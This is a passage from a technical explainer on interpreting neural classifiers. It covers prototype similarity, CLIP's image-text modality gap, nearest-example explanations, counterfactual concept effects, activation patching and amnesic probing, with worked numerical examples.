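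People's judgments of similarity can also differ from a network's. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports studies with nearly 1,000 participants. One of the networks, ProtoTree, arranges prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether a similarity exceeds a threshold. Its similarity scores correlated at only 0.06 with people's ratings of the same matches. Across the methods studied, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people rate vague concepts unreliably on fine scales, and that the study hid the networks' activation values. Unreliable ratings would lower the correlation, so 0.06 may exaggerate the disagreement. But the objection doesn't affect the compression experiment, which used no ratings.

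Matches that look right to people can also mislead them. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, report that a prototype network still recognised bird species with about 85% accuracy when its prototypes came from photographs of cars. Some matches looked plausible, such as a black wing with a black car door. They warn of confirmation bias, since people readily find a reason why two matched patches look alike.

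Later methods try to make the prototypes clearer. Elhadri and colleagues describe networks that show several patches for each prototype, and one that separates the contribution of colour but not of shape or texture. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) uses a person's feedback to split prototypes that mix different things. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) changes the similarity measure, computing it from the features two items share and the features only one of them has, so a user can trace a match to particular features. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) retrieves prototypes that look more like the input, improving on the best earlier method by an average of 17% on two automatic measures of visual similarity. Those measures are proxies for human judgements, and a closer visual match still wouldn't have exposed the compression artefacts. Elhadri and colleagues consider the gap between human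 and computed similarity unresolved.

### The gap between images and texts

A cosine between an image and a text also has a different scale from a cosine between two images. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space. For 5,000 photographs and their captions, the average image embedding was 0.82 away from the average text embedding, although every embedding had length one. The average cosine was 0.47 between two photographs and 0.51 between two captions.

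If these figures all come from the same embeddings, we can also calculate the average cosine $c$ between a photograph and an arbitrary caption. The squared distance between the two averages is $0.47 + 0.51 - 2c = 0.82^2$, so $c \approx 0.15$. The cosine between two unrelated photographs would then typically be about three times the cosine between a photograph and an unrelated caption. Matching captions score higher than unrelated ones, but *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) notes that even matching pairs have cosines far from 1.

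The gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings exists before training starts. Liang and colleagues found that a network with random weights already maps its inputs into a narrow cone, and that different random weights give different cones. CLIP has separate networks for images and texts, so it starts with two cones, and its training objective keeps them apart.

To see how the gap affects decisions, write the image embedding as $\mu_I + u$ and the label's text embedding as $\mu_T + v_k$, where $\mu_I$ and $\mu_T$ are the averages for images and texts. Their dot product is

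$$(\mu_I + u) \cdot \mu_T + \mu_I \cdot v_k + u \cdot v_k.$$

The first term is the same for every label, so it cancels in the softmax. It doesn't cancel in a comparison with a fixed threshold, so a threshold chosen on pairs of photographs could reject almost every correct caption. The second term is the same for every image but differs between labels, so it acts like a bias. Only the third term depends on both the image and the label.

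Closing the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings can make the classifier worse. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (Sato, Kiyama et al., 2026) shifts every image embedding by $-\alpha g$ and every text embedding by $+\alpha g$, where $g = \mu_I - \mu_T$ is the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. The two averages meet at $\alpha = 0.5$. Before the embeddings are rescaled to length one, this shift adds $-\alpha\, g \cdot t_k$ to the score of label $k$, plus terms that are the same for every label, so some labels gain more than others.

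Over ten datasets, the gap shrank steadily as $\alpha$ increased, while accuracy first rose and then fell. At the strength with the lowest accuracy, 33,804 correct predictions became wrong and only 5,238 wrong ones became correct. On average, 67% of the new errors in each dataset went to five labels. The labels that the formula favoured also tended to receive the most predictions. Sato and colleagues then tested the explanation by subtracting the calculated bias from the scores. Predictions became less concentrated in every dataset, and in most cases accuracy partly recovered. This is good evidence that the bias contributed to the errors, and it clearly shows that the average distance can improve while the margins get worse. The result applies to this correction, since another method, which narrowed the gap through further training, didn't have the same harmful effect.

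Removing the modality gap, the offset between image and text embeddings, matters more when a search engine ranks images and texts in one list, because the offset favours one kind of document over the other. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) removes it by subtracting the average image embedding from each image's embedding and the average text embedding from each text's embedding.

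### Showing the nearest training examples

A program can also show similar examples to explain the decisions of a classifier that doesn't use distances, as in "this is a cat because similar training images were cats". The program finds these images after the decision, so their similarity plays no part in the rule.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, proposed three minimum requirements for a measure of similarity:

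- **Randomised model:** the ranking of training examples should have little correlation with the ranking from an untrained network. A measure that gives the same ranking for both ignores what the classifier learned.
- **Identical class:** the most similar training example should have the label that the classifier predicted.
- **Identical subclass:** after the researchers randomly merge the original classes into two large ones and train on those, the most similar example should still come from the same original class.

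They compared measures on six datasets of images, texts and tables. The percentages below are average success rates.

| Measure | Randomised model | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of gradients | passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
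| Cosine of the raw inputs | failed | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | failed | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Influence function | passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |

The best measure compares the gradients of the loss, that is, the directions in which training on each example would push the network's weights. For a linear readout, Hanawa and colleagues show that it splits into two factors,

$$\cos(r, r')\,\cos(h, h'),$$

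where $r$ is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the example's label. With only two labels, the first factor is 1 if the examples have the same label and $-1$ if they don't. In the invented moderation classifier, take a flagged comment at $(10, 1)$ and two training comments, one allowed at $(10, -1)$ and one flagged at $(1, 1)$. The ordinary cosines are 0.98 and 0.77, so the explanation would show the allowed comment. The gradient cosines are $-0.98$ and 0.77, so it would show the flagged one.

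Gradient cosine therefore passes the identical-class test largely because it uses the training labels. The subclass test is more informative, since the label factor alone did no better than chance on it. The last layer's cosine did barely better on that test than a cosine of the raw inputs, which ignores the classifier.

Dot products fail as a measure of similarity because a training example with a very long vector can have a larger dot product with almost any input than a truly similar example does. The same few examples therefore appeared as explanations for many inputs, whatever their class. The influence function had this problem too. It also estimates something other than similarity, namely how much the loss on an input would rise if one training example were removed, so an influential example need not look similar to the input or share its label.

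Newer evaluations complicate the recommendation. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing language models' behaviour to their training data, finds that embedding similarity can beat gradient methods that need more compute. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, embedding similarity scored 0.989 and gradient similarity 0.567. On a version with more varied data, the scores were 0.585 and 0.442. The randomised-model test is also less decisive than it seems. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that several attribution methods, including influence functions, gave informative scores even on untrained networks, so some resemblance between the two rankings may reflect real structure in the data.

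The nearest example may not be the most useful one to show. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) selects examples by the features that matter for the predicted class. These examples represented the class better than ordinary nearest neighbours, though their average distance from the input was greater (6.87 against 4.92). *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses gradient cosine, then identifies the regions of the training image that produced the high score.

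*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the examples it retrieves to explain an output as ones the model represents as similar to that output, and does not claim that they influenced the output. Showing influence would require estimating what the model would have produced if it had been trained without those examples.

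## Which change in the input caused the new decision?

Cropping the invented website's advertisement may have removed its logo, price and plain background all at once. To find out which loss changed the decision, an experimenter can remove each feature separately and run the unchanged classifier on each version. This method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on models whose embeddings the company keeps private. Its weakness is that it is hard to change one property of a text or image without changing others.

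### The effect of a concept

A *concept* here is any property that a person can name, such as rudeness in a comment or fur colour in a photograph. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines a concept's effect on a classifier's output $f$ as

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = 0)].$$

The first term is the average output after giving every input the concept, and the second is the average after removing it from every input. If each input comes in two versions that differ only in the concept, the effect is the average difference between their outputs. Comparing inputs that already have the concept with inputs that lack it would introduce confounders, such as typos that are more common in rude comments.

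Suppose an editor rewrites three flagged comments on the invented website to make them polite, and each edit lowers the second coordinate by 2. Each score falls by 2, from 1 to $-1$, from 3 to 1 and from 0.5 to $-1.5$. Only the first and third decisions change, because the second comment had a larger margin. An experimenter should therefore state whether $f$ is the score or the label.

### When the edit changes too much

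Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed 14.1%, so the first result alone doesn't show that it is strongly sensitive to gender.

The same change to a concept can be worded in several ways, and each wording brings other changes that can affect the decision. Yang and colleagues propose comparing the targeted edit with a placebo edit, which changes about as much text but leaves the concept alone, to see whether the targeted edit has a larger effect. The two edits must be similar in size because paraphrasing more of the text can itself change more answers. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% when paraphrases altered 60% of the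 tokens instead of 5%.

Yang and colleagues used this placebo to re-examine a study that had found that language models' medical advice was sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Of 120 comparisons with size-matched paraphrases, only 5 were significant. All five involved the smaller of two Llama models and an edit that added exclamations and words like "really", and none involved gender. Fourteen of 24 combinations of edit, question and model exceeded the random variation in the models' sampled answers, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the placebo, so comparing the edits with random variation alone would have been too lenient.

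The test can detect strong effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers. But a concept whose measured effect is no larger than the placebo's may still have a small effect, since the medical comparisons used only 100 patient descriptions. Paraphrases that accidentally change the meaning also increase the placebo's measured effect, which makes a concept's effect harder to detect.

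Counting changed answers also ignores the direction of the changes. If paraphrases change answers at random and gender swaps always change them the same way, both can change the same number of answers, but only the gender swaps bias the result. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured direction in a test on biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. But the log-odds varied so widely between biographies that few were close to a tie, so the share of changed answers was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for the placebo.

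If the experimenter can name the unwanted change, they can measure its effect directly with a *crossed design*. Suppose polite rewrites on the invented website also tend to be longer. The experimenter writes four versions of each comment and records how many the classifier flags.

| Version | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | 80% | 60% |
| Polite | 30% | 10% |

An ordinary rewrite turns short, rude comments into long, polite ones, and the share of comments flagged falls by 70 percentage points. Politeness accounts for 50 of those points at either length, and length accounts for the other 20. The table would also show whether politeness mattered more in long comments than in short ones.

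*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to handle changes that nobody has listed. It studies reward models, which score a chatbot's responses, and uses a language model to rewrite the responses. A language model that turns a negative review into a positive one also tends to fix its typos, so comparing the rewrite with the original would mix the two effects. *RATE* therefore has the model turn the positive version back into a negative one and compares the two rewrites, neither of which has typos. If a rude comment with typos scores 1, its polite rewrite scores $-1.5$ and the rude rewrite of that scores 0.5, the usual comparison gives an effect of $-2.5$ and *RATE*'s gives $-2$.

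Reber and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect must simply add to the concept's effect. The second assumption can hold for a score but generally fails for a label, because the same fall in the score changes the label for some inputs and not others.

Other researchers screen the edits. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) requires, among other things, that a rewrite have 0.75 to 1.30 times as many words as the original. *UNMASK* (2026) removes suspicious cues from a text without changing its correct label, and it doesn't count replacing a cue with a near-synonym as removing it.

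### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

Before language models could edit text reliably, researchers paid people to do it. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews so that the food, service, ambiance or noise sounded better or worse, or was not mentioned, while everything else stayed the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals, and five people rated each one from one to five stars. Researchers can use these ratings to compare a concept's effect on people's ratings with its effect on a classifier's predictions. The classifier here is the language model BERT, trained to predict the stars.

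| Change from negative to positive | Effect on people's ratings | Effect on BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

BERT ranks the four concepts in the same order as people do, but it seems to give service and ambiance too much weight. There were no placebo edits, and many of the edits were substantial rewrites, so some of the difference could come from wording.

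Abraham and colleagues mainly used the reviews to test methods that estimate a concept's effect without seeing the edited text. Several of these methods work inside the classifier's embedding, for example by finding a direction for each concept. The best method overall was a simple baseline. It picks another real review with the desired values for all four concepts, then subtracts the classifier's output for the original review from the classifier's output for the chosen one. Only two other methods equalled it on any measure of error.

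### Using distance to choose a comparison

That baseline is a form of *matching*, which replaces the edited text with a real one that is similar in other respects. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, choose the real text by embedding similarity. To estimate the effect of changing concept $T$ to the value $t'$ in a text $x$, they search the texts that already have this value:

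$$x^* = \arg\max_{x' :\, T(x') = t'} \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x')), \qquad \text{estimated effect} = f(x^*) - f(x).$$

Here $\phi$ is a separate encoder and $f$ is the classifier under study. The cosine is used only to choose which text to compare. The explanation is the concept, and the size of its effect comes from the classifier's outputs.

For this to work, texts that are close in the embedding must match on the confounders. If the concept is service, the ideal comparison for Gat and colleagues' example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", is the same review with a friendly waiter. A review of a cosy place with great pizza and service is acceptable, because it also praises the food and the ambiance. A review that praises the service but complains about the food is a bad match, even if most of its words are the same.

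As Frias's audit showed, ordinary sentence encoders respond strongly to wording, so Gat and colleagues trained their own encoder. They taught it to rank texts in this order: edited versions that change only the right concept, real texts that agree on the confounders, edited versions that change the wrong concept, and other texts.

The embedding also mustn't separate the concept's values too well. If all rude comments lie far from all polite ones, even the closest polite comment is a poor match for a rude one. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes the same problem for statistical adjustment, where an embedding that perfectly predicts the concept leaves no comparable texts in the two groups.

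*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on artificial data with known effects. A program draws values for concepts such as gender, education and work experience from a fixed causal model, and GPT-4o writes a text from them. For the counterfactual, the program changes one value, updates the values that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and author profile. The table gives the average error of the estimated effects, which is comparable only within a column.

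| Source of the comparison text | Error on CEBaB (Gat and colleagues) | Error on LIBERTy (Toker and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| A language model edits the original | 0.28 to 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Match on predicted concept values | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Match with a general sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Match with an encoder trained to predict the label | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Match with Gat and colleagues' encoder | 0.52 | not tested |
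| Random match | 0.66 | not tested |

The ranking of the methods nearly reverses between CEBaB and LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because its reference texts were human edits, which language models imitate easily. On LIBERTy, the matched texts came from the same process as the reference texts.

The encoder trained to predict the label did no better than chance on CEBaB but did best on LIBERTy. It may have failed on CEBaB because it places reviews with the same star rating close together. The nearest match then has a rating similar to the original's, which shrinks the estimated effect towards zero. The errors for one classifier fit this explanation, since the encoder's estimates had a smaller Euclidean error than those from random matches (0.72 against 0.88) but did worse on direction (0.78 against 0.64). The LIBERTy result shows that this doesn't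 always happen, so an analyst should test an encoder on cases with known counterfactuals before relying on it.

Even a good encoder is limited by the texts it can choose from. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to the candidates, their encoder's error fell from 0.52 to 0.09. Most of the original error therefore came from a lack of suitable reviews.

### Changing a property gradually

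Edits can also vary in strength. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, give an image-editing model an instruction such as "change the fur color to black". They increase a setting that controls how closely the model follows the instruction, which produces a series of images with steadily darker fur. They run the classifier on every image and calculate

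$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(I_{x_i}) \right|,$$

where $I_{x_i}$ is the image at step $i$ and the slope comes from the outputs at neighbouring steps. With only two images, the score is the absolute difference between their outputs, as the supplement to the published version, *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, shows. A longer series can reveal effects that the two ends would miss. An age classifier might rate a young person as older when their hair turns grey, then as young again when it turns platinum blonde.

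Noise can also produce a high score, so Penzel and Denzler shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and recalculate the score each time. A smooth curve has smaller steps in its true order than in almost any shuffled order. They count an effect as significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a score as extreme as the real one.

To test the method on known biases, Penzel and Denzler trained three classifiers to tell cats from dogs. One was trained on animals of all colours, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. The classifier trained on dark cats and light dogs was right on 94% of test images with the same pairing of colour and animal, but on only 46% with the opposite pairing. They then darkened the fur or the background in a photograph of a dog.

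| Training images | Score for fur | Did darker fur change the label? | Score for background |
|---|---|---|---|
| All colours | 0.0099 | no | 0.00060 |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | yes | 0.00006 |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | yes | 0.00013 |

Fur colour clearly mattered more than the background. But the score hardly distinguishes the unbiased classifier from the biased ones, although only the biased ones changed their label. Like an embedding distance, it does not measure the direction of the change or the margin. The output curves are more informative because they show where the label changes. Averages over many images also separate the classifiers better. When Penzel and Denzler darkened light-furred cats, the unbiased classifier scored 0.0010 and the biased ones 0.0025 and 0.0041.

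All six scores in the table were statistically significant, even the tiny ones for the background. The shuffle test detects any output that follows the order of the edits, even if the classifier is responding to a flaw that grows as the edit gets stronger. The background edits came from the same editing model, so they are a useful rough control for such flaws. The fur scores were at least 16 times as high as the background scores. Some background edits failed visibly, so someone has to look at the images.

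Experimenters can also change the input without an editing model. Penzel and Denzler pasted the coloured patches found in many photographs of harmless moles into photographs of melanomas. A classifier trained on data with this bias had a score of 0.0053, compared with 0.0006 for one trained without it. On average, the biased classifier's diagnosis changed from melanoma to healthy. Penzel and Denzler also photographed toy animals on a turntable. The similarity CLIP computed between the photograph and the correct label was highest when the animals stood side-on.

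### Finding cues to test

So far the experimenter has had to think of the cue. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, present BEE, a method that nominates cues from the embedding. It requires a model like CLIP, which can embed the names of labels and concepts as well as the inputs. BEE sets each label vector to the embedding of the label's name and then trains the readout, so the label vectors move towards whatever helps to predict the labels in that dataset. Other programs collect concepts from captions of the training images and remove those that belong to the meaning of a label. BEE ranks the remaining concepts for label $k$ by

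$$w_k \cdot v_c - \min_{k'} w_{k'} \cdot v_c,$$

where $v_c$ is the embedding of the concept's name, and it cuts off the list where the curve of ranked scores bends most.

The product $w_k \cdot v_c$ is the score that the readout would give the word "firemen" if it were an input. Adding firemen to a photograph may not move the photograph's embedding in the direction of the word's embedding. The formula also subtracts only the lowest score, so one concept can rank highly for many of the 1,000 labels in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. The project's page on bit-ml therefore presents the output as a shortlist for further tests.

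Păduraru and colleagues tested three nominated cues for a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. For each, they generated 1,000 images of an animal with the cue, checked them by hand, and compared them with images of the animal alone.

| Animal | Added cue | Correct without the cue | Correct with the cue | Wrong label that BEE predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | firemen | 100% | 5.3% | fire truck, 93.4% |
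| Bernese mountain dog | shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |
| Mexican hairless dog | man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | crossword, 36.6% |

The model never gave the predicted wrong label to images of the animals alone. The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret, since any second subject can make the animal smaller or less central, and there was no control such as a peafowl with gardeners. But those changes wouldn't explain why the model labeled 93.4% of the peafowl with firemen as fire trucks. Adding firemen also reduced the accuracy of models trained separately on ImageNet, to 30.1% for ResNet-50 and 55.9% for the transformer ViT-L/16, so the cue probably comes from the dataset. We can't tell from three successes what share of BEE's nominations would pass such a test.

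The effect was much smaller in a test on medical notes. BEE had linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding". When the phrase was added to every note, the classifier's detection rate for notes with a finding fell by 2.2%.

### Setting two features against each other

Sometimes two features always occur together in the training data. If every training example is either Spanish code or English prose, a classifier can succeed by recognising either the language or the code. An off-diagonal test runs the classifier on the two missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code, to see whether it labels them by language or by the presence of code.

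In 2026, researchers ran this test on 663 pairs of text features with the language model Qwen3-1.7B. For example, language beat code. They used some of the pairs to calculate a single strength for each feature. In the remaining pairs, the stronger feature won 92.4% of the time when they fine-tuned the whole model and 96.5% of the time when they trained only a linear readout on its fixed embeddings.

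For the linear readout, embedding distance largely explains the winner. Let $\delta_A$ be the difference between the average embeddings of Spanish and English texts, and $\delta_B$ the difference between those of code and prose. If the two differences simply add, the average embeddings of the training classes differ by $\delta_A + \delta_B$, and a simple readout uses this direction. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, Spanish prose lies at $\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_A - \delta_B)$, so its average score is

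$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_A + \delta_B) \cdot (\delta_A - \delta_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \delta_A \rVert^2 - \lVert \delta_B \rVert^2\right).$$

The readout follows whichever feature moves the average embedding further. This distance between groups of texts predicts what a readout will learn, but it doesn't explain why one label changed. The relation was looser for the fine-tuned models. The rank correlation between their feature strengths and the embedding distances was 0.63 when embeddings were averaged over the passage, and 0.85 when they were taken at the token where the model answers.

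An experiment on inputs can show that a classifier's label depends on the language of a text, but not how the network detects the language or turns it into a label. Two networks that compute the same function respond identically to every edit, even if their layers work differently, so distinguishing them requires experiments on their internal states.

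## Which part of the representation carries the change to the output?

An experimenter can test whether part of a representation carries the change by copying that part from the changed input's run into the original input's run and letting the remaining layers finish the computation. If the original input's decision changes, that part carries at least some of the change. It need not be the part that differs most between the two inputs.

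### Four interventions on a state

Whole-state patching takes three runs. The experimenter runs the original input and saves its state $h$ at a chosen layer, then runs the changed input and saves its state $h'$ at the same layer. In the third run, the experimenter uses the original input again but replaces $h$ with $h'$ before the later layers run. The experimenter then compares the third run's label, and its margin for the originally chosen label, with those of the first run.

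If $h$ contains everything the later layers receive, the third run must reproduce the changed input's output, so it only checks that the software works. In a language model, however, each token has its own state. Replacing one token's state at one layer replaces only part of what the later layers receive, so the result shows whether that token's state carries the change at that depth.

Subspace patching replaces only part of a state. For a direction $u$ of length one, the experimenter adds only the component of the displacement $d = h' - h$ that lies along $u$. Removing a direction deletes the component of $h$ along $u$, and adding a direction moves $h$ along $u$ by a chosen amount. Neither needs a second input. In the invented moderation classifier, take the comment at $(10, 1)$, its heavy rewrite at $(4, -1)$ and the direction $u = (0, 1)$:

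| Intervention | New state | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | $h'$ | $(4, -1)$ | allow |
| Subspace patching | $h + (u \cdot d)\,u$ | $(10, -1)$ | allow |
| Removal | $h - (u \cdot h)\,u$ | $(10, 0)$ | tie |
| Addition of $-3$ | $h - 3u$ | $(10, -2)$ | allow |

Removal produces a tie because the first coordinate, the only one left, has no effect on the score.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

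Causal mediation analysis, a framework from statistics, divides the effect of a change into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Let $Y(x, z)$ be the output, such as a margin, when the network runs on input $x$ while the experimenter holds the chosen state at $z$. The state is $z$ on the original input $x$ and $z'$ on the changed input $x'$. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define three effects:

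$$\text{total} = Y(x', z') - Y(x, z),$$
$$\text{indirect} = Y(x', z') - Y(x', z),$$
$$\text{direct} = Y(x', z') - Y(x, z').$$

The indirect effect is the part of the change that disappears when the experimenter restores the state's original value in the changed run. If this part equals the total effect, the state carries the whole change.

Experimenters can also measure an indirect effect in the opposite direction by inserting the new value into the original run, which gives $Y(x, z') - Y(x, z)$. This version and the direct effect add up to the total. The inserted and restored versions are equal if the state's effect adds to that of the rest of the network, but they can differ greatly if the two interact.

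### Necessity and sufficiency

Inserting and restoring a state answer different questions. A part is *sufficient* if inserting its new value is enough to change the decision, and *necessary* if restoring its old value undoes the change. Suppose that two signals inside a classifier, $p$ and $q$, both switch from 0 to 1 when a user makes a flagged comment polite. The results for $p$ depend on how the later layers combine the signals:

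| Rule in the later layers | Insert the new $p$ into the original run | Restore the old $p$ in the changed run | Conclusion about $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow if either signal is 1 | allowed | still allowed | sufficient but not necessary |
| Allow only if both signals are 1 | still flagged | flagged again | necessary but not sufficient |

An experimenter who only restored $p$ under the first rule would wrongly conclude that it plays no part in the decision.

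Barez and colleagues score a group of components on necessity and sufficiency. The necessity score is the share of the network's performance that disappears when the experimenter replaces the group's states with reference values. The sufficiency score is the share that remains when the experimenter instead replaces everything outside the group. They judge that researchers rarely find a group that is small, necessary and sufficient, and that the groups researchers find typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

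Many studies report the inserted effect as a fraction of the total effect. This fraction can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and it becomes unstable when the total effect is close to zero, as it is for an edit that barely changes the margin. Reporting the raw changes as well avoids the problem.

### Turning a distance into an experiment

Suppose a study finds that changed decisions go with large distances. To test which part of the movement matters, the experimenter splits the displacement into perpendicular parts, $d = d_1 + d_2 + \dots$, and patches each part into the original run. Each part then has two shares:

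$$\text{share of distance} = \frac{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{share of effect} = \frac{m(h + d_i) - m(h)}{m(h + d) - m(h)},$$

where $m$ is the margin of the originally chosen label. The distances need squaring because the squared lengths of perpendicular parts add up to the squared length of the whole.

The heavy rewrite moves the invented comment by $(-6, -2)$, a squared distance of $36 + 4 = 40$.

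| Part that the experimenter patches | Share of squared distance | New embedding | Score | Share of effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 90% | $(4, 1)$ | $+1$ | 0% | flag |
| Second coordinate | 10% | $(10, -1)$ | $-1$ | 100% | allow |
| Both | 100% | $(4, -1)$ | $-1$ | 100% | allow |

The first coordinate accounts for 90% of the squared distance but has no effect on this decision. The engineer's earlier rescaling reduces that share to 8%, and the coordinate still has no effect.

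The margin identity gives these results at the readout without an experiment. Patching is more useful at earlier layers, where the effects of the parts may not sum to the total effect. In the invented earlier layer, the embedding is $(u, v)$, and the remaining layers turn it into a score of $uv/10$. If the rewrite moves this embedding from $(10, 1)$ to $(4, -1)$, the score falls from 1 to $-0.4$, a total effect of $-1.4$.

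| Part | Share of squared distance | Effect by inserting | Effect by restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 90% | $-0.6$ | $+0.6$ |
| $v$ | 10% | $-2.0$ | $-0.8$ |

Because $u$ multiplies $v$, reducing $u$ lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. The effect of $u$ therefore depends on $v$, and the experimenter has to report the value of $v$ at which it was measured. Inserting the new $v$ changes the label, and restoring the old $v$ changes it back. The change in $v$ is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the change in label, while the change in $u$ is neither.

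The experimenter should choose the parts before seeing the effects. A part can be a single coordinate, one of the few directions in which embeddings vary most, or a direction that stands for a concept. The experimenter can then take the same measurements on every pair of inputs, including pairs whose label stayed the same, to see whether the parts that contribute most to the distance also change the margin. If they don't, distance predicted the changed decisions only because those parts tended to change together with the parts that do affect the margin.

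### Decodable but unused

Researchers often choose a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a property of the input. If the first coordinate of the invented embedding again stands for a comment's topic, a probe could predict the topic perfectly even though the topic never affects the decision. In a real network, such information may be left over from earlier processing. Barez and colleagues add that a probe may instead be detecting something correlated with the property, such as word frequency rather than part of speech.

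To test whether a network uses a property, one can erase that property from its embeddings and measure how the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from the final embeddings, then removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until a probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how accurately BERT could still predict each word. Accuracy before erasure was about 94%, because the words were visible in the input.

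| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
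| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase in BERT's final embedding with 85% accuracy, but erasing this information didn't lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered it by 32 points, compared with 4 for erasing random directions, so the last step of word prediction depends on something in the part-of-speech directions. This test covers only the final embedding, so phrase boundaries may still matter earlier in the network, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, erasing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy, but only by about one point.

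The last row is much weaker evidence. BERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and random removal was nearly as harmful. To test whether the erasure had removed more than intended, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct property labels back to the network and retrained its last step. Word accuracy returned to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%, so that erasure had evidently removed other information too.

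Erasing too much can make an unused property look important. Suppose that rude comments on the invented website are more common under some topics, so a topic probe learns the direction $(5, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. Removing $(5, 1)$ from the comment at $(10, 1)$ leaves about $(0.19, -0.96)$, and the classifier allows the comment. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the topic affects the decision. Removing the correct direction leaves $(0, 1)$, and the comment stays flagged.

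Erasure can also be incomplete. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that after linear erasure at an early layer, a new probe can often recover the property at a later one. Linear methods can miss information that only a nonlinear layer extracts, such as the sign of the product $uv$ in the earlier example. Increasing an intervention's strength generally gave more complete control over the target property in the tests reported in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), but it also did more damage to other properties.

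A network may still use a property even if erasing it completely from the representation leaves the output unchanged, since the network may have a second copy elsewhere. Subspace patching with the probe's direction gives a second test. The experimenter takes the component along that direction from an input with the property and substitutes it for the same component in the run of an input without the property. If the output shifts accordingly, the network responds to the value of that component, which removal alone can't show.

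### Actor names in film reviews

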